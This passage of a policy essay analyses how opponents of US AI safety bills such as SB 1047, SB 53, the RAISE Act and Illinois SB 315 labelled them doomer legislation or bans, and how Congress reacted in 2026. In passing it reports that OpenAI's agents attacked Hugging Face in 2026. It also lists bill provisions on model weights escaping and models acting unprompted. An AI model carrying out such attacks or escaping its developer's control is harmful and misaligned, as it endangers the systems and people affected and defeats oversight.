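
Soares told the magazine *Intelligencer* that a meeting in Washington with one representative grew as others stopped by. About six members came through, he said, "frantically asking a bunch of questions" such as how much time was left. He didn't say, in the passage thezvi quotes, that they had read his book.

These stories are good evidence that ban advocates can get legislators' attention, and Casar's suggests that a reader can go on to sponsor a ban. But they come from people who are pleased with the result. A member who found the book absurd had no reason to visit Soares, and nobody would have reported that member's reaction. Measuring the book's effect on moderate rules would require knowing how undecided members voted on a testing or reporting bill, and whether the demand for a ban made them more or less likely to support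 it.

### What else changed in 2026

Some members of Congress were worried before the summer. At a gathering in April, Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked a panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026). But Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) described dozens of lawmakers with new proposals in September, and attributed that week's rise in concern to a viral warning from a departing Anthropic researcher. The Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier.

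Senator Ted Cruz changed his tone during the same period. In 2024 he had called AI's existential dangers "all theoretical". Now he said on television, "This is scary stuff", and hoped to make progress on a bill Senator Amy Klobuchar was working on to require developers to test their models with government experts. A real attack and a warning from inside a leading company are more obvious reasons for the change than Yudkowsky's writing, though Cruz may have read it privately.

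Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was "freaked out" by frontier models in 2023 and wanted regulation. A year later, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* reported that he was unconvinced Congress had to crack down on advanced AI. It credited a campaign by IBM, Meta, Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and others with easing key lawmakers' worries. In September 2026, Lieu signed a bipartisan letter that cited the Hugging Face attack and asked for laws on AI oversight, security and transparency. Ban advocates were campaigning throughout those years, so their presence alone doesn't explain why he changed his mind either time. The lobbying and the attack fit the timing better.

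Sanders's private briefing for senators combined several of these influences. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. A senator who left wanting stricter rules might have been persuaded by the famous scientist, the ban advocate or the investigator.

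At the institute's conference in Washington on 15 September, Casar won loud applause for saying that the country should ban AI too powerful for people to control. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, then presented a moderate bill she had introduced with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. She called it one of "a long sequence of small correct decisions", according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common* (2026). Next to Casar's proposal, hers may have looked safe to people who build AI. But her description could also reinforce fears that small rules lead to large ones.

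Leading the Future, a political committee funded by AI companies and investors, had said in August that Trahan and Obernolte "deserve particular credit" for working across party lines, but it hadn't endorsed their bill. The praise came before Sanders announced the ban, so the ban can't explain it. The day before the conference, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, met Obernolte and asked how he could help. By then a company might well have preferred Trahan's bill to Casar's, but OpenAI also had to answer for an attack by its own agents.

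Moderate proposals survived the autumn. In November, Wheatley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* that a new group had formed in Congress. That month, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (2026).

Casar has told audiences that his ban "isn't bold" but common sense, and cites polling that supports it. If voters come to agree, the ban will no longer make Hale look moderate by contrast, and might make her look timid. Casar says that independent auditors paid by the companies would not be enough on their own, and wants an agency like those that oversee nuclear technology. Progressives who share his view could vote against an audit bill because it requires too little, and Hale would lose their votes even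 if nobody called her a doomer.

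## How opponents labelled California's SB 1047

SB 1047 was stricter than the fictional Senator Hale's bill, but most of its rules were of the same kind. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced the bill in February 2024. Both houses passed it that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Investors, start-ups, academics, large AI companies and several members of Congress opposed it. Some opponents called its backers doomers, some pointed to the backers' donors, and some said it would work as a ban. The dispute therefore includes all three grades of merging, and the charges are easier to check than most because they concern a single text.

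### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and at a cost of more than $100 million. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning trained it further on new data, would have had duties only after using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the computing thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation. Falling training costs would therefore have exempted some models. If a training run cost $150 million in 2026 and a rival could repeat it for $75 million two years later, the rival would have had no duties.

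Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse and be able to shut it down promptly. It also had to write a safety and security protocol describing its tests and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish a redacted copy. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

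Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that, with little human oversight, did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition covered other harms of comparable severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

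The bill would have required developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and to report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from punishing employees who reported dangers. The attorney general could have sued over violations. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 per cent for a later violation, plus any damages a court awarded. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for a first violation and $60 million for a later one.

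Most of SB 1047's provisions concerned testing, reporting, auditing and liability. The rule against releasing a model with an unreasonable risk went further, since it could have kept a finished product off the market. It still fell short of licensing, because the company would have judged the risk first and the state would have had to go to court to challenge that judgement. The shutdown provision only required developers to be able to switch off models under their own control.

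### The amendments of August 2024

Wiener changed the bill substantially on 15 August, so a statement from July has to be compared with the July text. Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explained the changes on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which does the center's lobbying. In California, sponsors are outside groups that back a bill and often help to write it.

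| Subject | Before 15 August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | "Reasonable assurance" that a model poses no unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid such a risk |
| Statement to the state | Certified under penalty of perjury | Signed by a senior officer, with no new criminal liability |
| Civil penalties for developers | Possible before any harm or imminent risk | Only for violations that cause harm or imminent risk |
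| Oversight | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing agency, with a nine-member board |
| Fine-tuning | Threshold in computing power only | A cost of more than $10 million as well |

The change from assurance to reasonable care matters most for the charge that the bill was a ban. An assurance is a claim about how a model will turn out, while reasonable care, the usual standard in negligence law, concerns what the company did. A developer could meet that standard by testing and guarding its model as a careful company would, even if the model later caused a disaster.

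### What the investors wrote, and Wiener's reply

Two investors led the public campaign against the bill. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that Andreessen Horowitz had launched a website with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. The site claimed that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development". This claim is a forecast about competition and does not group anyone with advocates of a ban. Y Combinator, the accelerator run by Garry Tan, organised a letter in which start-ups claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

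On 1 July, Wiener (2024) answered both firms in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, complaining that they had spread inaccurate claims through letters, podcasts, social media posts and a website. He wrote that the bill did not require government permission to train or release a model, or ban models above a certain size. He called the claim about jail "categorically false", because perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, which does not include a mistaken forecast. He also rejected the claim that the shutdown and testing duties "could function as a de facto ban on open-source AI development". Anyone can download an open-source model, but Wiener said that the shutdown duty did not apply to copies beyond the developer's control.

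The phrase "de facto ban" equates the bill with a ban, though only on one way of distributing a model. Wiener's answer on shutdown is correct for the final text, in which the shutdown requirement covers only models and copies that the developer controls.

Wiener was right that his bill wasn't a ban on AI, but he made its liability provisions sound narrower than they were. He wrote that the attorney general could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then occurred. The bill's text at the time evidently allowed earlier suits, because KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote* listed the loss of that power as a key amendment in August. Even the final text let the state act on an imminent threat.

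Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on 2 August in a letter signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The letter doesn't use the word "doomer" or mention the bill's sponsors, their donors or a pause, and it calls protecting Californians "a laudable goal". Ramaswamy argued that compliance would cost start-ups too much and that the bill favoured closed models over open-source ones. He also objected on legal grounds, arguing that the bill interfered unconstitutionally with interstate commerce, that its terms were too vague, and that existing law already made it a crime to build bioweapons or carry out large cyberattacks.

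In his letter, Ramaswamy's harshest claim about the bill was that the attorney general could ask a court for the "full shutdown" or deletion of a model. That was a fair reading of the bill's text at the time. The August amendments removed the explicit mention of both remedies, along with the penalty of perjury and the new division, both of which Ramaswamy had also criticized. According to SC Media, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, wrote on X that the amendments were "window dressing".

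A year earlier, the firm's co-founder had published an essay about people "paid to be doomers", so the letter's mild tone does not show that the firm had changed its mind about the bill's backers. Ramaswamy was writing to the senator who could still amend the bill, and a legal objection was more likely than an insult to get a clause removed.

### A claim about proof, worked through

Andreessen Horowitz's campaign went further than its letter. Lovely reported in *Lies and deception* that the firm claimed developers would have to "prove that their models can't possibly be used" for any of the hazardous capabilities the bill defined. If this were true, the bill would have been a ban in effect, though the claim doesn't use that word.

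A company might train a $200 million model and find in testing that it refuses almost every request for help with a biological weapon, but that a patient expert can occasionally trick it into giving a useful answer. Under the standard the firm described, which a chemistry textbook would also fail, the company could not release the model. It could probably never release any model that powerful, because testing cannot rule out every trick someone might think of later.

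The version that the firm was criticising instead required the company to have a protocol that gave reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk. Under its text, such assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". After the amendments, the company would have had to take reasonable care. The company could block the trick its testers had found, hire outsiders to look for others, and compare the model's answers with what anyone could find in a library. It could then release the model unless the remaining risk was unreasonable. A court might disagree with the company about that risk, so the rule was a real burden, but a company could satisfy it.

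The campaign falsely claimed that "reasonable assurance" in the bill meant certainty. Ramaswamy's letter quotes the bill's sentence about certainty, so the firm's lawyers had seen the words that refute the claim. They used that sentence to make a better argument, that the bill ruled out certainty as the meaning of "reasonable assurance" without saying what the term did mean. A nervous company might respond to such vagueness by holding back a safe model. Lovely called the firm's claims lies, but a careless reading of the bill would have led to the same claim.

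### Posts, headlines and op-eds

Some of the bill's best-known critics did not use the label. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", which is ordinary criticism of a bill. She cited the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who wrote in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate the open-source community. Li's claim comes close to equating the bill with a ban on open-source models. Like the firms' claim about a de facto ban, it overlooks that the shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled.

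Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, reported that Tan had replied on X to a list of the bill's supporters with links to EA, some of them funded by Jaan Tallinn, by writing "EA just doing EA things". The list may well have been accurate, but Tan was inviting readers to judge the bill by its supporters without addressing its contents.

News reporters also used this language. Goldman wrote that the dispute might look "at first glance" like a clash between accelerationists and doomers, whom she described as pessimists who push for guardrails. She added that this framing hid serious issues. Her definition would still cover anyone who supported SB 1047 out of fear for humanity, whether or not they wanted a pause. The Pluribus News headline *AI ‘doomsday’ bill survives crucial Calif. test* applied a related word to the bill itself, although the article described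 it as a bill to regulate the most powerful models.

*Reason*, a libertarian magazine, published the clearest case of association in August 2024. *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* never uses "doomer", but "Doomsday-Driven" conveys the same idea. The article said that Sam Bankman-Fried, Dustin Moskovitz and Tallinn had backed an AI safety movement that "has pushed to pause AI research" because it expected human extinction. The next paragraph said that the Center for AI Safety, funded by Moskovitz's Open Philanthropy, had swayed lawmakers with one-sided stories. A reader would naturally conclude that the center wanted a pause and that the bill was part of the effort to get one.

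The article's only quotation from the center was its 2023 statement on extinction, which proposed no policy. Parts of the movement had asked for a pause, and Tallinn co-founded the institute that published the pause letter, but Reason didn't show that the center agreed with them. It also didn't claim that SB 1047 was itself a pause, so its argument relies on association.

### Pirate Wires on the bill's backers

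The fullest use of the label came from Dean W. Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Lovely had named as one of the bill's good-faith critics, in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, which he wrote for Pirate Wires shortly before the final votes. He said that after the release of ChatGPT almost every group working on AI policy was "led by doomers", mostly people who came from the EA community and had its funding, and that their network had become a "doomer echo chamber". However, a short news item from Pirate Wires (2024), dated 13 August, summarised the opposition to the bill and Ramaswamy's letter without using the word "doomer".

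Ball distinguished Wiener from the people he called doomers, writing that "both Wiener and the doomers are unreliable narrators". According to Ball, Wiener acted from his own belief that Congress would never regulate technology and that California therefore had to do it for the whole country. But Ball largely undid this distinction by also writing that Wiener's stance on AI was "the same as EA's".

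Ball's evidence of association concerned both AI and housing. The Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and Ball said that the center had drafted the bill "in all but name". He also reported that Open Philanthropy had given about $5 million to campaigns for more housing, a cause Wiener had championed for years. Of that, $500,000 had gone to California YIMBY by the time it sponsored one of Wiener's housing bills. The center's funding and its role in drafting the bill are relevant to SB 1047. The housing donations show that Wiener and Open Philanthropy knew some of the same people and both wanted California to build more, which gives little reason to suspect that either wanted to stop technology.

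Ball's essay also equated SB 1047 with the end of open models, saying that the bill "sets the stage for the gradual death of frontier open-source AI". The bill's text gives this forecast some support. It required developers to guard against "unsafe post-training modifications", which is much harder after strangers have downloaded a model. A company that could not do so might have kept its most powerful models on its own servers, but it could still have built and sold them. Even if Ball's forecast was right, the bill would have ended one way of distributing frontier models while their development continued.

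| Statement | Form | Words used | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz, 2 August | Formal letter | "troublingly vague" | None |
| The same firm's campaign | Public claim | "can't possibly be used" | Equation |
| Claim that Wiener quoted from the two investors' campaign | Public claim | "de facto ban" | Equation, for open-source AI only |
| Tan | Post on X | "EA just doing EA things" | Association |
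| Casado | Post on X | "window dressing" | None |
| Reason | Article | "Doomsday-Driven" | Naming by a related word, and association |
| Ball | Essay | "doomers", "gradual death" | Naming and association, and equation for open-source AI |

### The proposal on models above 10²³ operations

As evidence of what the bill's backers really wanted, Ball wrote that the Center for AI Safety had "earlier this year" proposed stringent regulation of models trained with more than 10²³ operations. He counted this among proposals for a de facto ban on any open-source model larger than GPT-3, a 2020 model. He did not name the document he was referring to. Nirit Weiss-Blatt attributed a similar proposal, with the same threshold, to the center.

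The Center for AI Policy, a different organisation with a confusingly similar name, put its own model bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), online in March 2024 and formally announced it on 9 April in *Model Legislation* (2024). The organisation had said in a job advertisement the year before that it wanted a federal authority to license frontier AI development (Center for AI Policy, 2023). The bill would have set up a federal office with emergency powers, permits for AI systems and monitoring of hardware.

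thezvi (2024) went through the bill section by section in *RTFB* and found that it put no restrictions on systems trained with less than 10²⁴ operations, ten times the figure Ball gave. Above that threshold, a developer would have to register its training plan, test the system every month, and stop training if the system scored 80 per cent on any of several benchmarks. Systems of "high concern" would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the model and its deployment. Officials would score each application, and thezvi complained that a company could follow every rule and still not know whether it would get a permit.

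This is licensing, and it would have been harsh on open-source developers. A deployment permit would cover one version of a model and a specific set of users, but someone who puts a model online for anyone to download cannot say who will use it. If Ball had this bill in mind, it was defensible to call it a "de facto ban" on powerful open-source models, but he named the wrong organisation and the wrong threshold.

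A mix-up is possible, since the year and the strictness both fit the Center for AI Policy. The evidence for one is thin, however. 

Ball names both organisations in the same essay, and Weiss-Blatt makes the same attribution, although one of them may have relied on the other. The Center for AI Safety probably did make some proposal with that figure.

SB 1047 did not contain this proposal, whoever made it. The bill's threshold was 10²⁶ operations, a thousand times higher than the proposed 10²³, and a model also had to cost more than $100 million. Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had used that much computing power. The proposal is fair evidence of what a sponsor might have liked, but if Wiener was right, SB 1047 exempted every model that companies had released by then.

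### What the sponsors wanted

The bill had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice and Economic Security Action California. The blog Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill, described the third as a generic progressive nonprofit. That group's main interest was CalCompute, a plan for public computing power that the bill also included.

Opponents were right that fear of extinction helped to produce SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten said that the bill would make companies reduce the risk of existential catastrophe, and proudly concluded that "AI doomers are willing to stand up to Big Tech". The fear also showed in the bill's list of safety incidents that developers had to report. These included the "escape" of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and a model acting without a user's request, if these made critical harm more likely.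 *Reason* quoted an AI researcher who thought that the bill seemed like science fiction. That objection has become less convincing since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in 2026.

The link to a pause is weaker. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which funded the center, had said he would favour a pause, but neither Ball nor *Reason* quoted anyone at the center asking for one. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, was advising xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, while promoting the bill. He told Bloomberg that most companies were already testing their models and that the bill would turn this practice into law.

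Hendrycks had also co-founded a start-up that might have sold compliance services under SB 1047. Ball reported this as a possible conflict of interest, and after Pirate Wires wrote about it, Hendrycks said he would give up his stake. The complaint was reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that he wanted to halt AI development, since a compliance business needs customers who are still building models.

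Musk came closer to being a ban advocate behind the bill, since he had signed the pause letter in 2023 and endorsed SB 1047. But by 2024 he owned a company that the bill was likely to cover, and he presumably would not have endorsed a law that he expected to shut it down.

Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, told KQED that people could support the bill without believing that "AI-terminator-wakes-up-and-kills-everyone scenarios" were plausible. He mentioned the design of biological weapons and hackers taking down critical infrastructure. Calvin was a lobbyist with an obvious reason to say this, but Ball also provided evidence for it. In a comment after the veto, which Astral Codex Ten quoted, Ball noted that more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA had joined the campaign and that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk. He thought they simply disliked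 AI. Opponents therefore could not infer a fear of extinction from support for SB 1047.

### The veto

According to Senator Scott Wiener's office, the bill passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*) and the Senate by 29 to 9 (*Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*).

Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because he thought it was too narrow, whereas opponents had called it a ban. In the part of his veto message that Astral Codex Ten reproduced, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more so. He also worried that the bill might curtail innovation. He did not mention doomers, donors or a pause in that passage.

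In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, published by his office, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He rejected any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis, but welcomed Newsom's agreement that the risks were real and that California should help reduce them. Astral Codex Ten doubted that Newsom meant what he wrote, since hardly anyone had opposed the bill for regulating too few models, and suspected that wealthy donors had persuaded him. If so, the published reasons are a poor guide to why the bill failed, and they don't rule out that talk of doomers influenced him in private.

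Ball was conciliatory after his side won. A few weeks after writing about the AI safety movement's "doomer echo chamber", he described the movement as generally pro-science and "techno-optimist", and as a long-term friend of people who want technological progress. He suggested splitting SB 1047 into smaller pieces and seeking agreement on audits, whistleblower protection or transparency. Wiener included some of these measures in SB 53 the following year.

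## How opponents labelled reporting, transparency and audit rules

SB 1047 could have kept a finished model off the market, so its opponents had some reason to compare it to a ban. Most other AI rules of the period required less. If opponents matched their labels to what a rule required, they should have used milder labels for a duty to file reports than for SB 1047, and harsher ones for a plan to make companies wait for approval.

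### The reporting duty of October 2023

President Joe Biden announced an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Part of it relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. According to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023), companies building especially large models would have to tell the government about their training, their cybersecurity and their safety test results. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, which SB 1047 later used too. Owners of large computing clusters also had to disclose the clusters' locations and computing power, as Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* explained, but the order didn't require anyone to get a licence.

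The Washington Times (2023) reported complaints from big technology companies and free-market groups that President Biden's executive order on AI could smother innovation and slow the country down in the global AI race. A columnist quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI executive order spurs concerns of government's private sector regulation* called it unconstitutional for agencies to regulate private companies this way. Forbes wrote of "regulation run amok". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, headlined his column "White House Executive Order Threatens to Put AI in a Regulatory Cage" and mocked fears taken from "dystopian science fiction books and movies". An investor at In-Q-Tel, which funds technology for US intelligence agencies, said that small start-ups were afraid of the reporting requirement, according to The Washington Times (2024). It probably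 affected few of them directly, since the reporting threshold was well above anything an open-source project had trained.

None of these responses equated supporting the rules with wanting AI stopped. Thierer came closest, but he ridiculed a fear without saying that the people who held it wanted to stop AI. Critics on social media were probably ruder. *Reactions to the Executive Order*, a LessWrong post that quoted both Forbes and Thierer, called some hostile responses "unhinged" because they treated a few reports from giant companies as the first step towards strangling AI. Predicting this is a way of equating reporting rules with stopping AI.

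The post's writer, who fears an AI catastrophe, agreed with those critics that the order would partly "lay groundwork for regulating computing power", and he thought no other proposal could plausibly prevent or slow the creation of AGI until it was safe. A commenter added that later laws would be easier to write once official documents had defined terms such as "model weights" and "compute thresholds". Opponents could fairly quote both remarks as evidence that some supporters hoped for much more than reports, but neither shows what Biden's staff intended. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, traced the order to broader worries about "societal harms", including discrimination by algorithms and lost jobs.

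President Trump repealed the order after he returned to office in 2025.

### SB 53 and two federal bills

Governor Newsom signed Scott Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed the first. The law makes large developers of frontier models write and follow protocols for catastrophic risk, publish transparency reports and report regularly to the state, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). It grew out of recommendations by a working group Newsom convened after the veto. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach as "very light-touch".

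There is no clear case of an opponent calling SB 53 a doomer bill. This is only modest evidence that none did, because an insult in a podcast or a deleted post is easy to miss. Still, it is a striking change from 2024, when critics applied all three grades of merging to a bill by the same senator. SB 53 resembled one of the smaller bills that Dean Ball, one of those critics, had recommended after the veto. Some large companies were also friendlier this time. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* noted that Anthropic had backed SB 53, that OpenAI said it was "pleased" with the new law and that Meta called it a step in the right direction. These reactions from three companies that build AI would have made it harder to call SB 53 a ban on AI.

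In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, written in mid-2026, Ball recalled that certain officials in Washington and their allies had considered state transparency laws a bigger threat than the catastrophes those laws were meant to prevent. A leaked draft of an executive order had dismissed the danger as a "purely speculative suspicion". This was an objection to the reason for a reporting law, not a claim that the law's drafters wanted AI stopped.

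Two federal bills introduced the same month went further than SB 53. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, by Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of the most advanced AI systems could not release them without taking part, and would risk fines of at least $1 million a day. The AI LEAD Act, by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, would let people harmed by an AI system sue its developer under product liability law. Neither bill had passed by the end of 2025.

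Too little is known about how opponents described either bill to grade the labels. Such evidence would be useful because Hawley is a conservative Republican and would be hard to portray as part of an EA network. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September 2026 David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser, said that product liability should discipline AI companies in place of an approval regime. Sacks wasn't endorsing the AI LEAD Act, but he was recommending one of the moderate rules, so he can't have objected to every legal duty on AI companies.

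### Sacks against Anthropic

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, Sacks attacked Anthropic, the largest company to have openly supported the bill. He had already questioned its motives in May 2025. According to Freedom Bunker, a partisan site sympathetic to him, he said on his podcast that mass unemployment and superintelligence beyond human control were "legitimate things to worry about", but that Anthropic exaggerated them and had "an agenda".

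The October quarrel began with "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay by Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who runs its policy work. CNBC's *Anthropic CEO disputes Trump AI czar David Sacks claims* (2025) reported that the essay set off an online debate about regulation. On 14 October Sacks replied to Clark on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quoted both phrases the same day.

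Clark replied politely that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and shown it the importance of a federal standard. He said Anthropic would "love" to work with the administration. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, then defended Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI for trying to deploy AI "thoughtfully, safely", and accused other laboratories of disregarding safety. Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump". The argument had little to do with SB 53 by the time Elon Musk endorsed Sacks's reply in one word, as Fortune (2025) reported, and Hoffman told Sacks that he evidently hadn't read the post.

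Dario Amodei replied at length on 21 October and avoided personal attacks. He complained of "inaccurate claims" and wrote that Anthropic agreed with the administration on "key areas of AI policy". He noted that the company had praised some of Trump's executive orders and that he had met the president at an energy summit in July, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). He also said that Anthropic had supported SB 53 only after the bill exempted all but the biggest laboratories, a point that 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* described as more substantive than the rest.

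Sacks was accusing Anthropic of being one of Andreessen's "bootleggers", a company that wants to keep building AI while regulation shields it from competitors. "Doomer" implies a different charge, that someone sincerely fears AI. Anthropic was worth $183 billion at the time, mostly because investors expected it to sell better models in future, and a ban on developing them would have destroyed much of that value. The word "fear-mongering" also suggests a company that spreads fear for profit.

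A hypothetical reporting law that costs every developer $5 million a year shows how the barrier could work. A company with revenue of $10 billion would pay 0.05 per cent of it, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million would pay 25 per cent and might give up. The large company might then support the law because it burdens smaller competitors. If the law exempted developers with revenue below $500 million, the start-up would pay nothing and the large company would lose that advantage, at least until the start-up grew past the limit. The exemption in SB 53 is therefore good evidence against the charge of capture, though not against the charge of wanting AI banned.

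Sacks had some evidence for his suspicions. Gizmodo reported that Anthropic spent $910,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly triple the previous quarter's total, and CNBC reported that it had opposed a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws. But opposing the moratorium doesn't mean Anthropic wrote the state laws that followed, and Gizmodo found little evidence that it was single-handedly responsible for them. Wiener had been trying to regulate frontier models since 2023.

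### The RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Its lead sponsor was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the state assembly who had worked in the technology industry. The bill required the largest AI companies to publish protocols against serious misuse, such as help with biological weapons, and to disclose serious incidents, with civil penalties for companies that did not comply. As passed, it also barred companies from releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $30 million, according to TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*. The bill fell between SB 53 and SB 1047 in strictness.

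Bores consulted OpenAI and Anthropic while drafting the bill, and he removed outside audits because, he said, the industry refused to accept them. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, he called the result "the strongest AI-safety law in the country" and "basic transparency". Both could be accurate, because other states required so little.

The concession didn't win over Leading the Future, the industry-funded political committee. In November 2025, when Bores was running for Congress, its leaders accused him of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the country's ability to lead on AI. Someone who followed the AI debate could easily have taken "ideological" to refer to effective altruism. But in the quoted words, the leaders didn't call Bores a doomer, mention his donors or claim that his bill was a ban, so the words fit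 none of the three grades.

People around the committee were less careful. Newstalk ZB's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in midterms* reported that the committee hoped to sideline a faction "known in tech circles as 'AI doomers'", which had asked Congress for more regulation. Andreessen called that faction's efforts "doomer astroturf", meaning a paid campaign disguised as a popular one. The phrase combines naming with association, but he applied it to a whole lobby, not to the RAISE Act in particular. *Consider supporting Alex Bores*, an appeal on the EA Forum, quotes Bores's campaign saying that mailers against him used grievances from "tech Twitter" that ordinary voters wouldn't understand, though the campaign had an obvious interest in making the mailers sound ridiculous.

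The choice of target suggests that opponents cared about more than the rule. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Micah Lasher, who was running against Bores, had co-sponsored the same act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Judged only by the policies he had backed, Lasher would have seemed at least as alarming as Bores. The committee nevertheless concentrated on Bores, perhaps because he had led the work on the bill and was making AI safety a theme of his campaign.

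Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version of the act in December 2025, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics*.

### Illinois and compulsory audits

The audits that Bores had given up became law in Illinois seven months later. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Auditors will check every year whether each company keeps its own safety commitments. From 1 January 2027 developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and the law protects employees who raise concerns.

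SB 315 is stricter than SB 53, which lets companies publish their safety plans without an outside check, but its reception was, if anything, milder. AnIntent's *Illinois SB 315 Requires Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI Labs* reports that the Illinois House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reports that trade groups objected to its liability provisions, its standards and its possible effects on open-source work. These objections were about the law's contents, and no prominent critic seems to have called the bill or its sponsors doomers. A local insult might have escaped notice, but the unanimous House vote suggests that no one there was persuaded the bill was a step towards banning AI.

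### "A DMV for AI"

In May 2026 *The New York Times* reported that the White House was considering government review of AI models before their release, a stronger measure than any of the state laws. The Verge's *How David Sacks crashed and burned in the White House* (2026) called this the worst nightmare of Sacks, who had left his post in March. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* applied the insult "doomer" to an administration whose own adviser had helped to spread it.

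The following month Trump signed an executive order that set up a nominally voluntary testing programme. Ball argued that it was "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". On 12 June the Commerce Department cut off foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's frontier models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. Sacks publicly defended the administration and said "the ball is in Anthropic's court", according to Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026). No state reporting law had taken a model away from its users. Sacks evidently judged this restriction partly by who had imposed it and why.

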